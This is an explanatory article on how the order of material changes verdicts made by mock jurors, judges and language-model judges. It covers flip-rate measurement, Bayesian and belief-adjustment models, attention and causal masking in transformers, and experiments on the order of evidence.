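# Order and Recency Effects in AI-Assisted Adjudication and Review

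## How order enters a decision made with AI

An order effect is a change in a decision caused only by the order in which the decider receives the same material. Jurors, judges, claims handlers and software reviewers all receive their material in some order, and so do the language models that now help them by summarising files, comparing arguments or proposing an outcome. The effect is unusually easy to observe in a model, because anyone can give it the same case in two different orders and compare the answers.

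In a hypothetical building dispute, a roofer claims the last £8,000 of the price, and the homeowner refuses to pay because the roof leaked in its first winter. A model is given an agreed statement of facts and one page of argument from each side, and has to name the party that should win. With the roofer's page first, the model finds for the roofer. When the homeowner's page is moved to the front, with no change in wording, the model finds for the homeowner. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, swapped the parties in summaries of real appeals that had divided the judges, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

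Either ruling on the roof might be defensible. The homeowner would complain that the position of a page in the file decided the case, and no court could give that as a reason in a judgment.

### The terms

Earlier material weighs more in a primacy effect, and later material weighs more in a recency effect. The roof dispute shows primacy because the side listed first won both times. If the side listed last had won both times, it would have shown recency. The same decider can show primacy in some cases and recency in others, which makes order effects much harder to measure.

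Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a number, score or opinion seen beforehand. It overlaps with order effects when a figure influences people more if they see it before the evidence than if they see it afterwards. Researchers usually test for the two differently. An anchoring experiment might show some people a high damages figure and others a low one, while an order-effect experiment gives everyone the same material but varies its order.

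Model judges are language models asked to decide between parties, answers or options, or to grade work. In research on them, position bias means a consistent preference for whatever appears in a given place, such as first or last. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of models that compare chatbot answers, found a strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first answer.

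A model can reverse its verdict in many cases when the sides swap places and still have no position bias, meaning no steady preference for one position, if half of the reversals favour the side that came first and half favour the side that came second. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls the tendency to reverse "position sensitivity" to distinguish it from position bias. On its controlled pairs of answers, position bias was close to zero (0.04 or less), but the models still differed in how often a change of order reversed their verdicts.

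A case is close when competent deciders disagree about it or the evidence is nearly balanced. The standard example in research on legal decisions is a split appeal, in which at least one judge on the panel would have ruled the other way.

### Three places where order enters

Order enters most obviously through the material within a single case. A model answers from its context, which is all the text it has when it answers, and that text has a sequence even if nobody chose it deliberately. Either the claimant's statement or the respondent's has to come first, and a bundle sorted by date presents the evidence in a different order from one sorted by party. A code reviewer goes through the changed files in the order the review tool lists them. People also tend to receive evidence over hours or days and may form an opinion after each item (step-by-step judgment), whereas a model usually gets the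 whole file at once and answers at the end. But a user can also give the model the file piece by piece and ask for a view each time.

Order also enters through the sequence of cases. When a judge hears a list of applications in a morning, or a claims handler works through a queue, a strong claim may make a middling one right after it look worse. An operator can prevent this in a model by starting each claim with an empty context. But if a user pastes forty claims into one conversation, the model has the other thirty-nine, and its own answers to them, in its context when it reaches the last.

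The last way order enters is specific to decisions that a person and a model make together, and it depends on which of them gives a view first. A judge who opens the model's recommendation before reading the file sees an opinion before the evidence, which is the classic setting for anchoring. The judge can avoid this order by reading the file and writing down a provisional view before opening the recommendation. A user can likewise put an opinion into the model's context before the model has produced anything, for example by writing "I am inclined to dismiss this claim, do you agree?"

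### Where AI assists deciders now

Judges in England and Wales have had secure versions of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, since at least November 2025, the justice minister Sackman (2025) told Parliament in *Courts*. The senior judges' policy, set out in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026, allows AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning or assessment of the evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output and remains fully accountable for it. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, lists the pilots behind the policy, including summarising,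 transcription, building chronologies and analysing documents.

More AI tools are planned for the Crown Court, which tries the most serious criminal cases and had a backlog of 80,200 at the end of 2025, according to official figures in Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. In its press release of 9 June, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026), the government promises AI legal assistants for research and case analysis, with trials in "highly controlled environments" before any use in court. It also describes a separate tool that would help judges find cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) pointed out that the assistants did not yet exist when ministers announced them.

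None of these tools decides a case, but all of them can affect the order in which a judge encounters information. A summary puts some material first. A chronology presents events in the order they happened rather than the order in which the parties told them, which may suit one party better. A tool that groups similar hearings changes which case a judge hears just before another. A judge with a duty to review a tool's output can conscientiously fulfill it by reading the file either before or after the output.

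Outside the courts, models sometimes have a more direct role in the decision. The American Arbitration Association, a private body, has an AI arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to check. In June 2025, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, announced a trial called WISeR. In the trial, technology companies in six states use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. In software projects, models now comment on proposed code changes, often before a human reviewer has looked at the code.

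### How to measure an order effect

Suppose a model judge decides 100 two-party cases twice, once with each party presented first. In 82 cases, the same party wins both times. In the other 18, the winner changes with the order. The party presented first wins each time in 12 of these cases, and the party presented second wins each time in the other 6.

| Cases | What happens | Hearings | Wins for the side heard first |
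|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | The same party wins in both orders | 164 | 82 |
| 12 | Whoever comes first wins | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | Whoever comes second wins | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | | 200 | 106 |

This judge's flip rate, the share of cases in which the winner changes when the two sides swap places, is 18%. The side heard first wins 106 of the 200 hearings, or 53%, but that figure alone understates how much order affects the judge's decisions.

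If $a$ is the share of cases that go to whichever side comes first and $b$ the share that go to whichever comes second, the flip rate is $a + b$, while the first side's share of the wins is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$. Flips in opposite directions therefore add up in the flip rate but cancel in the share of wins. A judge with 9 flips each way in 100 cases would have an 18% flip rate and give the first side 50% of the wins. Real models come close to this. GPT-5.1, at its medium reasoning setting, changed the winner in 17% of Suttle and Lillis's trials when the order was reversed, and chose the first party in 51% of hearings.

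Position bias is also harder to establish than order dependence. If each of the 18 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would still occur about 24% of the time. These 100 cases are therefore weak evidence that the judge favours the first side, but much better evidence that its verdicts depend on order.

Counterbalancing means presenting the material in each order equally often, so that no side gains from its position. This makes the totals fair, but it doesn't help the parties in the 18 cases, because each will normally get one hearing in one order.

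Researchers usually cannot measure the flip rate in people, because a juror cannot hear the same trial again with a fresh mind. Instead, they give one order to one group and the reverse order to another, then compare the groups. If people behaved like the model judge in the example, the experiment would show a given party winning 6 percentage points more often when it came first, which is $a - b$, but would not show that order had decided 18 cases in 100. A study of jurors can therefore find a small average effect even if reversing the order would have changed a larger share of individual verdicts.

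*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists "conflict rate" for the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped, "position consistency" for the share that stay the same, and "preference fairness" for how strongly a judge favours a given position. A second survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), adds "repetition stability", which concerns a different problem.

### Flips that have nothing to do with order

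A model may give a different answer when it receives the same input again. The share of verdicts that change this way is the repeat noise, and a raw flip rate includes it. If resending the 100 cases in their original order changes 5% of the verdicts, then order accounts for 13 of the 18 percentage points in the raw flip rate.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use this subtraction for a whole range of irrelevant changes to a prompt, a swap of the two answers among them. They send each original prompt twice and the altered prompt once, and call the difference the excess. They also show that it errs on the cautious side. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that the swap alone would change and $r$ the repeat noise. If both act on the same verdict, the second change undoes the first and the observer sees nothing. When the two are independent,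 the observed flip rate is

$$q(1-r) + (1-q)r,$$

and subtracting $r$ leaves $q(1-2r)$, which is never more than $q$. In the example, 13 points of excess would mean that order alone changes about 14.4% of verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues prefer the uncorrected figure, because chance and order probably strike the same close calls, in which case the correction could go wrong. Their bound needs no independence, only that chance changes verdicts on the swapped prompts as often as on the repeated ones.

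The best-known figures on legal questions leave the size of repeat noise unclear. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 questions from split decisions of US federal appeals courts and sent each one 20 times to three models, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the same arguments differently. These percentages count every question with at least one deviating answer in 20. A question that split 19 to 1 counts, although two of its answers drawn at random would disagree only one time in ten, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many questions with splits close to that. Repeat noise in the sense used here, with one resend per case, must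 therefore have been well below these percentages.

Those models are also at least two generations old. The order effect has nearly disappeared in five models from 2026 when they compare answers to ordinary user questions. When Lukassen and colleagues sent these models the same pairs of answers again, they repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repetition alone did, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024.

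Order effects persist in some AI judges. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested models that judge edited images. One of them, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 10.5% when the same input was resent unchanged. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, among the stronger of eight judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two written answers traded places. That figure is not adjusted for verdicts that would change on a repeat run without a swap.

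Part of the spread comes from the models and part, very likely, from how close the cases are. Lukassen and colleagues examined this directly in typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Across most of the irrelevant changes they tried, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The same model should therefore flip more often on split appeals than on a test set in which one answer is plainly better, so a low flip rate on the easier cases is a poor guide to contested ones.

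## Why the order of evidence can change a decision

### The Bayesian benchmark

Researchers usually compare real deciders with Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true before any evidence (the prior odds) by a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence, which gives the posterior odds. An item's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

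Suppose an adjudicator in the roof dispute starts with even odds that bad workmanship caused the leak. A surveyor finds loose flashing, the metal strip that seals a roof's joints, and this is six times as likely if the workmanship was bad. Weather records show an exceptional storm on the night before the leak. A badly built roof would probably have leaked in ordinary rain already, so say the storm is only a third as likely if the workmanship was bad. The posterior odds are

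$$1 \times 6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2,$$

or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. If the adjudicator reads the surveyor's report first, the probability rises from 50% to 86% and then falls to 67%. If the weather records come first, it falls to 25% and then rises to 67%. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so both routes end in the same place.

This holds even when items of evidence depend on each other. Say two neighbours each report that the roofers went home at noon every day, and either statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the second neighbour is only repeating what the first one said, then whichever statement the adjudicator hears second adds nothing, and its likelihood ratio is 1. The total is 4 in both orders and never 16. In general, for a claim $H$ and items $A$ and $B$,

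$$P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid A, H) = P(A, B \mid H) = P(B \mid H)\,P(A \mid B, H).$$

An item can therefore rightly count for more when it arrives first, as long as the final belief comes out the same.

One could try to reconcile order effects with Bayes' rule by treating the order as further evidence, so that the probability of guilt given "A, then B" may differ from the probability given "B, then A". Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) object in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* that this is post hoc, because the theory then gives no basis for predicting primacy, recency or no effect.

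Bayesian models can produce order effects more naturally in surveys than in verdicts. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a survey in which people gave noticeably different answers about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore depending on which politician the interviewer asked about first. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) derives such effects from the respondent's prior belief that the two questions are correlated. But a survey records answers along the way. A verdict comes after all the evidence is in, so under the Bayesian benchmark the order of the evidence should not affect it.

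### When order should matter

The benchmark concerns the order in which a decider receives material, not the order in which events happened. The order of events is part of the evidence and can matter to the decision. For example, if the homeowner complained of damp a week before the storm, the storm did not cause the damp. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) make the same distinction in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*. They write that people can often learn something about what happened from the timing of information, and that order effects are interesting because they also appear where the timing seems to mean nothing. Shuffling the pages of a dated chronology leaves the order of events clear, but if there are no dates, a reader will probably infer the order of events from the order of the pages, so shuffling them changes the evidence.

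A reply also belongs after the argument it answers. The homeowner's reply that "Clause 4 only excludes the gutters" means little to an adjudicator who has not yet seen the roofer rely on clause 4. An ideal reasoner would remember the reply and make sense of it later, but real deciders may miss the point, and the homeowner's case then suffers because the file was confusing. Experimenters who want to measure the effect of order alone should therefore swap statements that can be understood independently, not an argument and its rebuttal.

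Some evidence changes the meaning of other evidence. If the surveyor admits to inspecting the wrong house, the report about loose flashing becomes worthless. Under Bayes' rule, this is true whether the admission comes before or after the report. People seem to struggle with this. In an experiment by Lagnado and Harvey (2008), described by Wojciechowski and colleagues, discrediting one item also lowered mock jurors' belief in an earlier item, even when the two were unrelated.

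Finally, order carries information when somebody has chosen it for a reason. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that prosecutors sometimes hold evidence back until a later stage as a tactic. A judge who knows this can reasonably ask why a document appeared so late. None of these reasons applies when an experimenter swaps two self-contained pages at random, so a changed verdict in that setting is hard to defend.

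### Adjusting a belief one item at a time

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, which much of the later research on order effects was designed to test. In this model, people treat their current belief as an anchor and adjust it up or down as each piece of evidence arrives. Order matters because the size of each adjustment depends on the current belief.

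The model has an evaluation mode for tasks in which people weigh evidence for and against a claim. Let $S$ be the current belief, between 0 and 1. An item against the claim, of strength $n$, lowers belief in proportion to the belief there is to lose. An item for the claim, of strength $p$, raises it in proportion to the room left above it:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S - \alpha S n \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_{\text{new}} = S + \beta (1 - S)\,p.$$

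The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively, and both equal 1 in the example below. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the mechanism as a contrast or surprise effect, in which bad news weakens a strong belief more than a weak one and good news strengthens it less. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the effect of bad news in terms of the anchor, saying that the same disconfirming item has more impact when the anchor is larger.

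Take a belief of 0.5, one item of strength +0.6 and one of strength −0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Starting from a belief of 0.5, the positive item has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 4 and the negative item the same effect as a likelihood ratio of ¼, so under Bayes' rule they cancel. They don't cancel in the belief-adjustment model, because the first item always moves the belief away from the second, so the second has a larger effect than it would have had at 0.5. If the positive item comes first and raises the belief to 0.8, the negative item then lowers it by 0.48, whereas a likelihood ratio of ¼ would lower it by 0.30.

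A little algebra shows how large the gap between the two orders has to be. For one item on each side it is

$$\alpha \beta\, p\, n,$$

here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the starting belief drops out altogether. So order should matter most where both sides have strong evidence, which describes many close cases. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) did find larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and training did not remove them.

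The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains in applying it to auditors. Two supporting items of strengths $p_1$ and $p_2$ (with $\beta = 1$) leave a remaining doubt of $(1-S)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ and, as with Bayes' rule, this product is the same in either order.

If people update their beliefs as the equations describe, hearing a dispute issue by issue would remove most of the advantage of speaking last. Suppose each side has four items of strength 0.2. If one side presents all four before the other begins, belief ends at 0.33 or 0.67, depending on which side went first. If the sides alternate item by item, it ends at 0.45 or 0.55.

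Bergus and colleagues (1998) asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a woman had an infection, in an experiment that *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) uses as its example. The average estimate started at 0.67. Among physicians who first saw her history and physical examination, it rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they saw the laboratory results. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59. If the strength of each item is set from its effect when seen first, the belief-adjustment model gives final estimates of 0.51 and 0.63, while Bayes' rule gives 0.58 for both orders. The model correctly gives a higher final estimate when the laboratory results come first, and it matches one of the two final estimates almost exactly, but it overstates the gap between them. The figures are group averages, so this is only a rough check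 of the model.

### One judgment at the end, or one after each item

When mixed evidence is judged step by step, as assumed so far, the model predicts recency. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996) sets out this prediction and then tests it using a simulated radar screen.

The prediction changes when people give a single opinion at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in short, simple tasks, but recency again in complex ones, including legal tasks. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain that combining many items into one judgment puts a heavy load on memory, so people update their opinion as they go instead. The prediction is firm only if somebody classifies the task beforehand. Otherwise, an experimenter can call the task complex after finding recency, or simple after finding primacy.

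The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are similarly underspecified. Hogarth and Einhorn say they vary from person to person because some people take negative evidence more seriously than others. Wang and colleagues object that the model doesn't identify where such differences come from, and propose confidence as the source. They argue that a belief based on little experience changes too much with each new item, which produces the order effect. In their radar experiment, recency faded as people had more practice with feedback, although Zhang and colleagues had found that it persisted after a shorter course of training.

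Giving an opinion partway through the evidence may also affect later judgments. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite work by Yearsley and Pothos (2016) in which people who had to judge guilt more often along the way became less likely to abandon their initial belief. Under Bayes' rule, giving an opinion should have no effect, because a juror who thinks guilt is 65% likely can answer yes or no without changing that estimate. The reported effect also works against the recency that step-by-step judgment is supposed to produce, and the belief-adjustment equations have no term for it.

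### Building a coherent story

In the belief-adjustment model, each item of evidence has a fixed strength and only its impact varies. Rival theories drop that assumption. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that jurors build a story of causes and motives that accounts for the evidence, then choose the verdict that fits it. An item's weight depends on its place in the story. For example, a photograph of damp plaster is strong evidence in a story about a careless roofer but weak evidence in one about a bathroom without a fan.

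The legal scholar Dan Simon and the psychologist Andreas Glöckner have each worked on a more general version, in which people's beliefs and their assessment of the evidence adjust to each other until they are consistent. Someone leaning towards the roofer starts to find the surveyor less reliable, which makes the roofer's account look better.

Paul Thagard's computer model Echo represents this process as a network in which each belief is a node. Positive links connect beliefs that support each other, and negative links connect beliefs that conflict. Activation spreads along the links until the network settles on the set of beliefs that fit together best. Wang and colleagues point out that Echo processes all the evidence at once and cannot handle evidence that arrives in sequence, and they built an extension, UEcho, that can. Echo shows that seeking coherence does not create an order effect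 by itself. A decider who interpreted nothing until the last page would have no early interpretation to influence how they read later evidence. Order matters when the decider has partly formed a view before the rest of the evidence arrives.

Engel, Glöckner and Timme explain in *Defendant should have the last word* that either early or late evidence can have more influence. An adjudicator who reads the roofer's page first may form a tentative view that the builder was competent, and then interpret the homeowner's photographs as showing condensation, which is a primacy effect. But if the early pages leave the case ambiguous, the last item may settle it and lead the adjudicator to reinterpret everything before it. This is a recency effect, which Engel and colleagues found in their mock case. The theory allows for both effects, so finding one of them is not on its own evidence for or against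 it. A better test is whether people's ratings of individual items shift towards the verdict they end up choosing, which the theory requires and the belief-adjustment model does not.

According to Qiao and Lagnado, the story model implies that people care about how events connect, so it should make little difference to a single judgment at the end whether the prosecution or the defence goes first. They found no order effect in that condition, but did find recency when people judged step by step. Under the story model, it should matter whether the evidence follows the story, and Pennington and Hastie reported that jurors reached stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence came in narrative order than when it was grouped by legal issue. Under the belief-adjustment model, alternating the two sides issue by issue should reduce the last speaker's advantage, but the story model suggests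 that it also breaks up the narrative and so helps the side with the weaker story.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked people how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, which let them calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person. In the step-by-step condition, people's estimates broadly matched those calculations at every stage, but the order of evidence still changed their final estimates. People may have rated the same item as stronger when it came later, which would fit the coherence account. Or departures from Bayes' rule that were too small to detect individually may have added up over the eight items. Comparing ratings of the same item in the two orders would help separate these explanations.

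Another group of researchers has replaced the probability theory itself with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, without the physics, because in it the order of two operations can change the result. An arrow in an abstract space represents a belief, and taking in a piece of evidence means projecting the arrow onto the part of the space that fits the evidence. Projecting the arrow onto one line and then another leaves it on the second line, while reversing the order leaves it on the first. The researchers propose that people look at a prosecution case and a defence case from different points of view that they cannot hold at once. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* reports that this approach fitted jury-style judgments by 291 people better than two earlier models with the same number of adjustable constants. However, Wojciechowski and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't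 prove the judgments are rational. It also doesn't rule out that simpler processes produce the same pattern.

### Memory

The oldest of the three explanations is that people forget. Miller and Campbell argued in 1959 that order effects in belief come from memory, and that later evidence weighs more because earlier evidence fades. This predicts a recency effect that grows with the delay between the two sides. A related theory, based on attention, predicts primacy, because if people listen less closely as a hearing goes on, later items make less of an impression. Wang and colleagues criticize this second theory for not explaining what makes attention decline.

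Memory alone probably does not explain why the order of evidence matters. Wang and colleagues report that direct comparisons in the 1960s found people's beliefs to be largely independent of which items they could recall. This makes sense if people form an opinion as they hear the evidence and then remember the opinion better than the details. However, Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence led to more convictions when it came late in a trial, and their analysis suggested that jurors' recall of it contributed.

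The best remedy depends on which of the three accounts is right. If forgetting is the cause, giving the jury a transcript should reduce the effect. A transcript would help much less if jurors had already formed a story, because they would reread it with that story in mind. If the cause is step-by-step adjustment, waiting until the end to ask for an opinion should help, at least in cases simple enough for people to keep all the evidence in view.

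### How a language model takes in a sequence

A language model has the whole file in its context when it answers, so the first page is still available to it. The order of the evidence can affect its answer because of how the model moves information from one part of the text to another.

The model splits the file into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, a step called attention. To set the weights, the model computes a "query" for the token being updated and a "key" for each token it could draw information from. A closer match between query and key gives a larger weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model produces the next word of its answer from the last token's list, so the evidence can affect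 the verdict only if information from it reaches that list.

In most language models, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, a restriction on attention called causal masking. If the roofer's page comes first, the model's internal representation of that page is the same whatever the homeowner says, while its representation of the homeowner's page takes the roofer's into account. Swapping the pages reverses this, so the model works with different representations of both pages even though the words are the same. A human adjudicator can reread the roofer's page after seeing the homeowner's reply. A model can draw on the earlier page when processing later tokens, and it can quote from that page if it writes out its reasoning before answering, but it does not recompute its representation of that page.

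One-directional attention also gives early tokens more paths to influence the last position. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) isolates this effect with a simplified model in which every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. For a four-token text, a reader can calculate each token's contribution to the last position by hand.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
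|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, with shortcuts | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

With one layer, the last of four tokens takes a quarter from each position. With two layers, it takes a quarter from each of four tokens that have already mixed in the tokens before them. Token 1 is in all four of those mixtures, while token 4 is in only one. Each further layer increases the advantage of the earlier tokens.

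The last row adds residual connections, which carry each token's own list forward to the next layer alongside the attention mix. The two have equal weight here. The final token now keeps a large part of its own information, and the lowest point moves to the third token. This produces a U shape that favours the start and the end over the middle.

Another component, position encoding, gives the model information about each token's position. A common version, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the match between them depends on how far apart they are. The match tends to weaken with distance, which favours text near the end, where the answer begins. Many engineers have blamed this for models making less use of text in the middle, and they have usually responded by changing the encoding so that the match weakens less with distance.

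### A proof about untrained models

Chowdhury proved that the U shape is there before a model has learned anything and without any help from position encoding. A new model starts with random weights. Its queries and keys are then unrelated, so on average each token does spread its attention evenly, as in the table. For a long text and $H$ layers, causal masking alone gives a point at fraction $x$ of the way through an influence of

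$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

This grows without limit towards the start of the text and, in a deep model, is tiny in the middle. The shortcuts add a separate spike at the last token and raise the middle somewhat, because they let some information skip most of the layers. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, since rotating random queries and keys only produces other random queries and keys.

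The measurements agree with the proof. In an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2, a small model with half a billion parameters, Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions affected the output at the end. The curve closely matched the formula, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE left its shape nearly unchanged. The most influential positions affected the output about 100 times as strongly as the least influential. In the trained version this ratio was about 1,000, so ordinary training had made the valley deeper.

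Training added features that the formula lacks. The spike at the last token spread back over the final 10% to 15% of the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model also showed new spikes where one excerpt ended and the next began, and a smaller U shape within each excerpt. A case file has many such joins, so if larger models behave the same way, a paragraph's place within its own document might matter as well as the document's place in the bundle.

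This finding does not establish that the order of evidence would change a verdict. Chowdhury measured influence, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and does not claim that this equals accuracy in finding a fact. A trained model can give a token in the middle a very large weight if its key matches the query, and the proof sets no limit on how well a model can learn to do this. Chowdhury also did not test models trained specifically to use the middle of long texts. The trained model in the study is tiny by current standards, and 2,048 tokens is only a few pages. Direct tests are needed to determine how well current models handle long files.

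Even with a perfect U shape, which party gains would depend on the layout of the whole request. Instructions to the model typically come first and the question last, so they occupy the two favoured places and both parties' pages fall in between. Moving the question to the top, or adding a page of instructions at the bottom, would change which party's pages are closer to a favoured place.

The shape also does not explain one of the clearest findings on split appeals, that GPT-5.1's reversals in Suttle and Lillis's trials went in both directions almost equally. If the model only gave more weight to one position, nearly all its reversals would favour the party in that position. Something about the individual case must determine which order helps which side. One-directional attention could be responsible, because it creates different representations for each order. So could a process like human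 coherence-seeking, in which one side's opening happens to frame the dispute better than the other's. The proof about untrained models cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model with random weights produces no meaningful judgment of the case.

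## Experiments on the order of evidence with jurors, students and judges

Most experiments that give different groups the same evidence in different orders find recency, meaning that later evidence weighs more. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, list thirteen earlier studies, of which eleven found recency, one found primacy and one found both. Other reviews cite several more cases of primacy. The size of the effect varies a lot, and some experiments find it in people's estimates of guilt but not in their verdicts.

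### Mock jurors and the last piece of evidence

In four studies by Costabile and Klein, mock jurors, volunteers who play the part of a jury, convicted more often when the last witness gave the incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. The pattern held for both admissible and inadmissible evidence. According to *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, it also held despite instructions to hear everything before deciding. Costabile and Klein found a link with recall, but this does not establish the cause, because people who have decided to convict may also find incriminating evidence easier to remember.

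Engel and colleagues moved all of one side's evidence instead of a single item. Their participants, whose average age was in the low to mid-twenties, judged an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. They saw each item once on a screen and could not go back. In the first study, 221 people saw either all the incriminating evidence first or a balanced mixture of the two sides. Those who saw the incriminating evidence first, and so ended with the defence's best points, put the probability of guilt 7 to 12 percentage points lower than the other group did. They also convicted less often, but a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five if order had no effect (p = 0.21).

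The second study, with 332 people, added the reverse order. The balanced group's conviction rate was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the group that saw the exculpating evidence last. The rate in the group that saw the incriminating evidence last was almost 15 points higher than the balanced group's. The conviction rate therefore differed by about 25 points between groups that saw the same evidence in opposite orders. By an earlier Bayesian calculation, the evidence made guilt more than 99.9% likely, but the groups' average estimates ranged from 53% to 69%.

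About half the participants also had to say midway which verdict they leaned towards. After seeing mainly incriminating evidence, about 60% leaned towards guilt, compared with 12% of those who had seen exculpating evidence. The difference reversed in the final verdicts, where the researchers' statistical model gave conviction rates of 33% for the first group and 58% for the second.

Engel and colleagues also tested whether coherence-seeking produced the effect. Participants rated each type of evidence twice, first in everyday stories unrelated to crime and again after their verdict. Their ratings shifted by 4% to 5% of the scale towards the verdict they had chosen. But the shift was about the same size in every order, so it does not explain why order mattered.

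In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (Schweitzer and Nuñez, 2021), participants convicted more often when the last piece of evidence was strong than when it was weak. The case was a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. In one version, the fingerprints and a video confession were strong, while the DNA and the eyewitness were weak. A further study with a different trial and six pieces of evidence again found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

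If all four items pointed towards guilt, as their descriptions suggest, the order effect is hard to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model as set out earlier, which predicts none when the evidence agrees. The result fits better with the idea that people average the strength of the evidence. A juror who hears a confession and then a hesitant eyewitness may become less confident of guilt, even though the eyewitness's testimony also points towards guilt.

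### Why ratings and verdicts can disagree

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Law and order effects*, gave 407 law students a murder case with incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. They expected a primacy effect but found a recency effect in the students' ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty. The conviction rate did not change with the order.

A rating can move without changing the verdict because a verdict has only two values. If a juror convicts only at 90% certainty or more, an order of evidence that raises the juror's estimate from 60% to 70% does not change the verdict, but one that raises it from 85% to 95% does. The effect on convictions depends on how many people are close to their own threshold. In the second safe-theft study, average estimates differed by 11 to 15 points between the two extreme orders, and conviction rates differed by about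 25 points. Engel and colleagues attribute the larger change in verdicts to their instruction to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt.

Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the law students' conviction rate may have stayed steady because new evidence takes time to affect a person's verdict after it changes their estimate. A short file could therefore change the estimate but not the verdict. Nobody has tested this by varying the amount of evidence in the same case. Until somebody does, experiments that record only ratings can't reliably show how many defendants would get a different verdict.

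### One judgment or several

Qiao and Lagnado tested whether order effects depend on how often people give an opinion. They wrote a case loosely based on the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons, with four pieces of evidence for each side. In the first study, 81 people received the items one at a time and judged guilt after each. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction (p = 0.01). Another 78 people read each side's evidence as a set, and order made no reliable difference to their estimates or verdicts.

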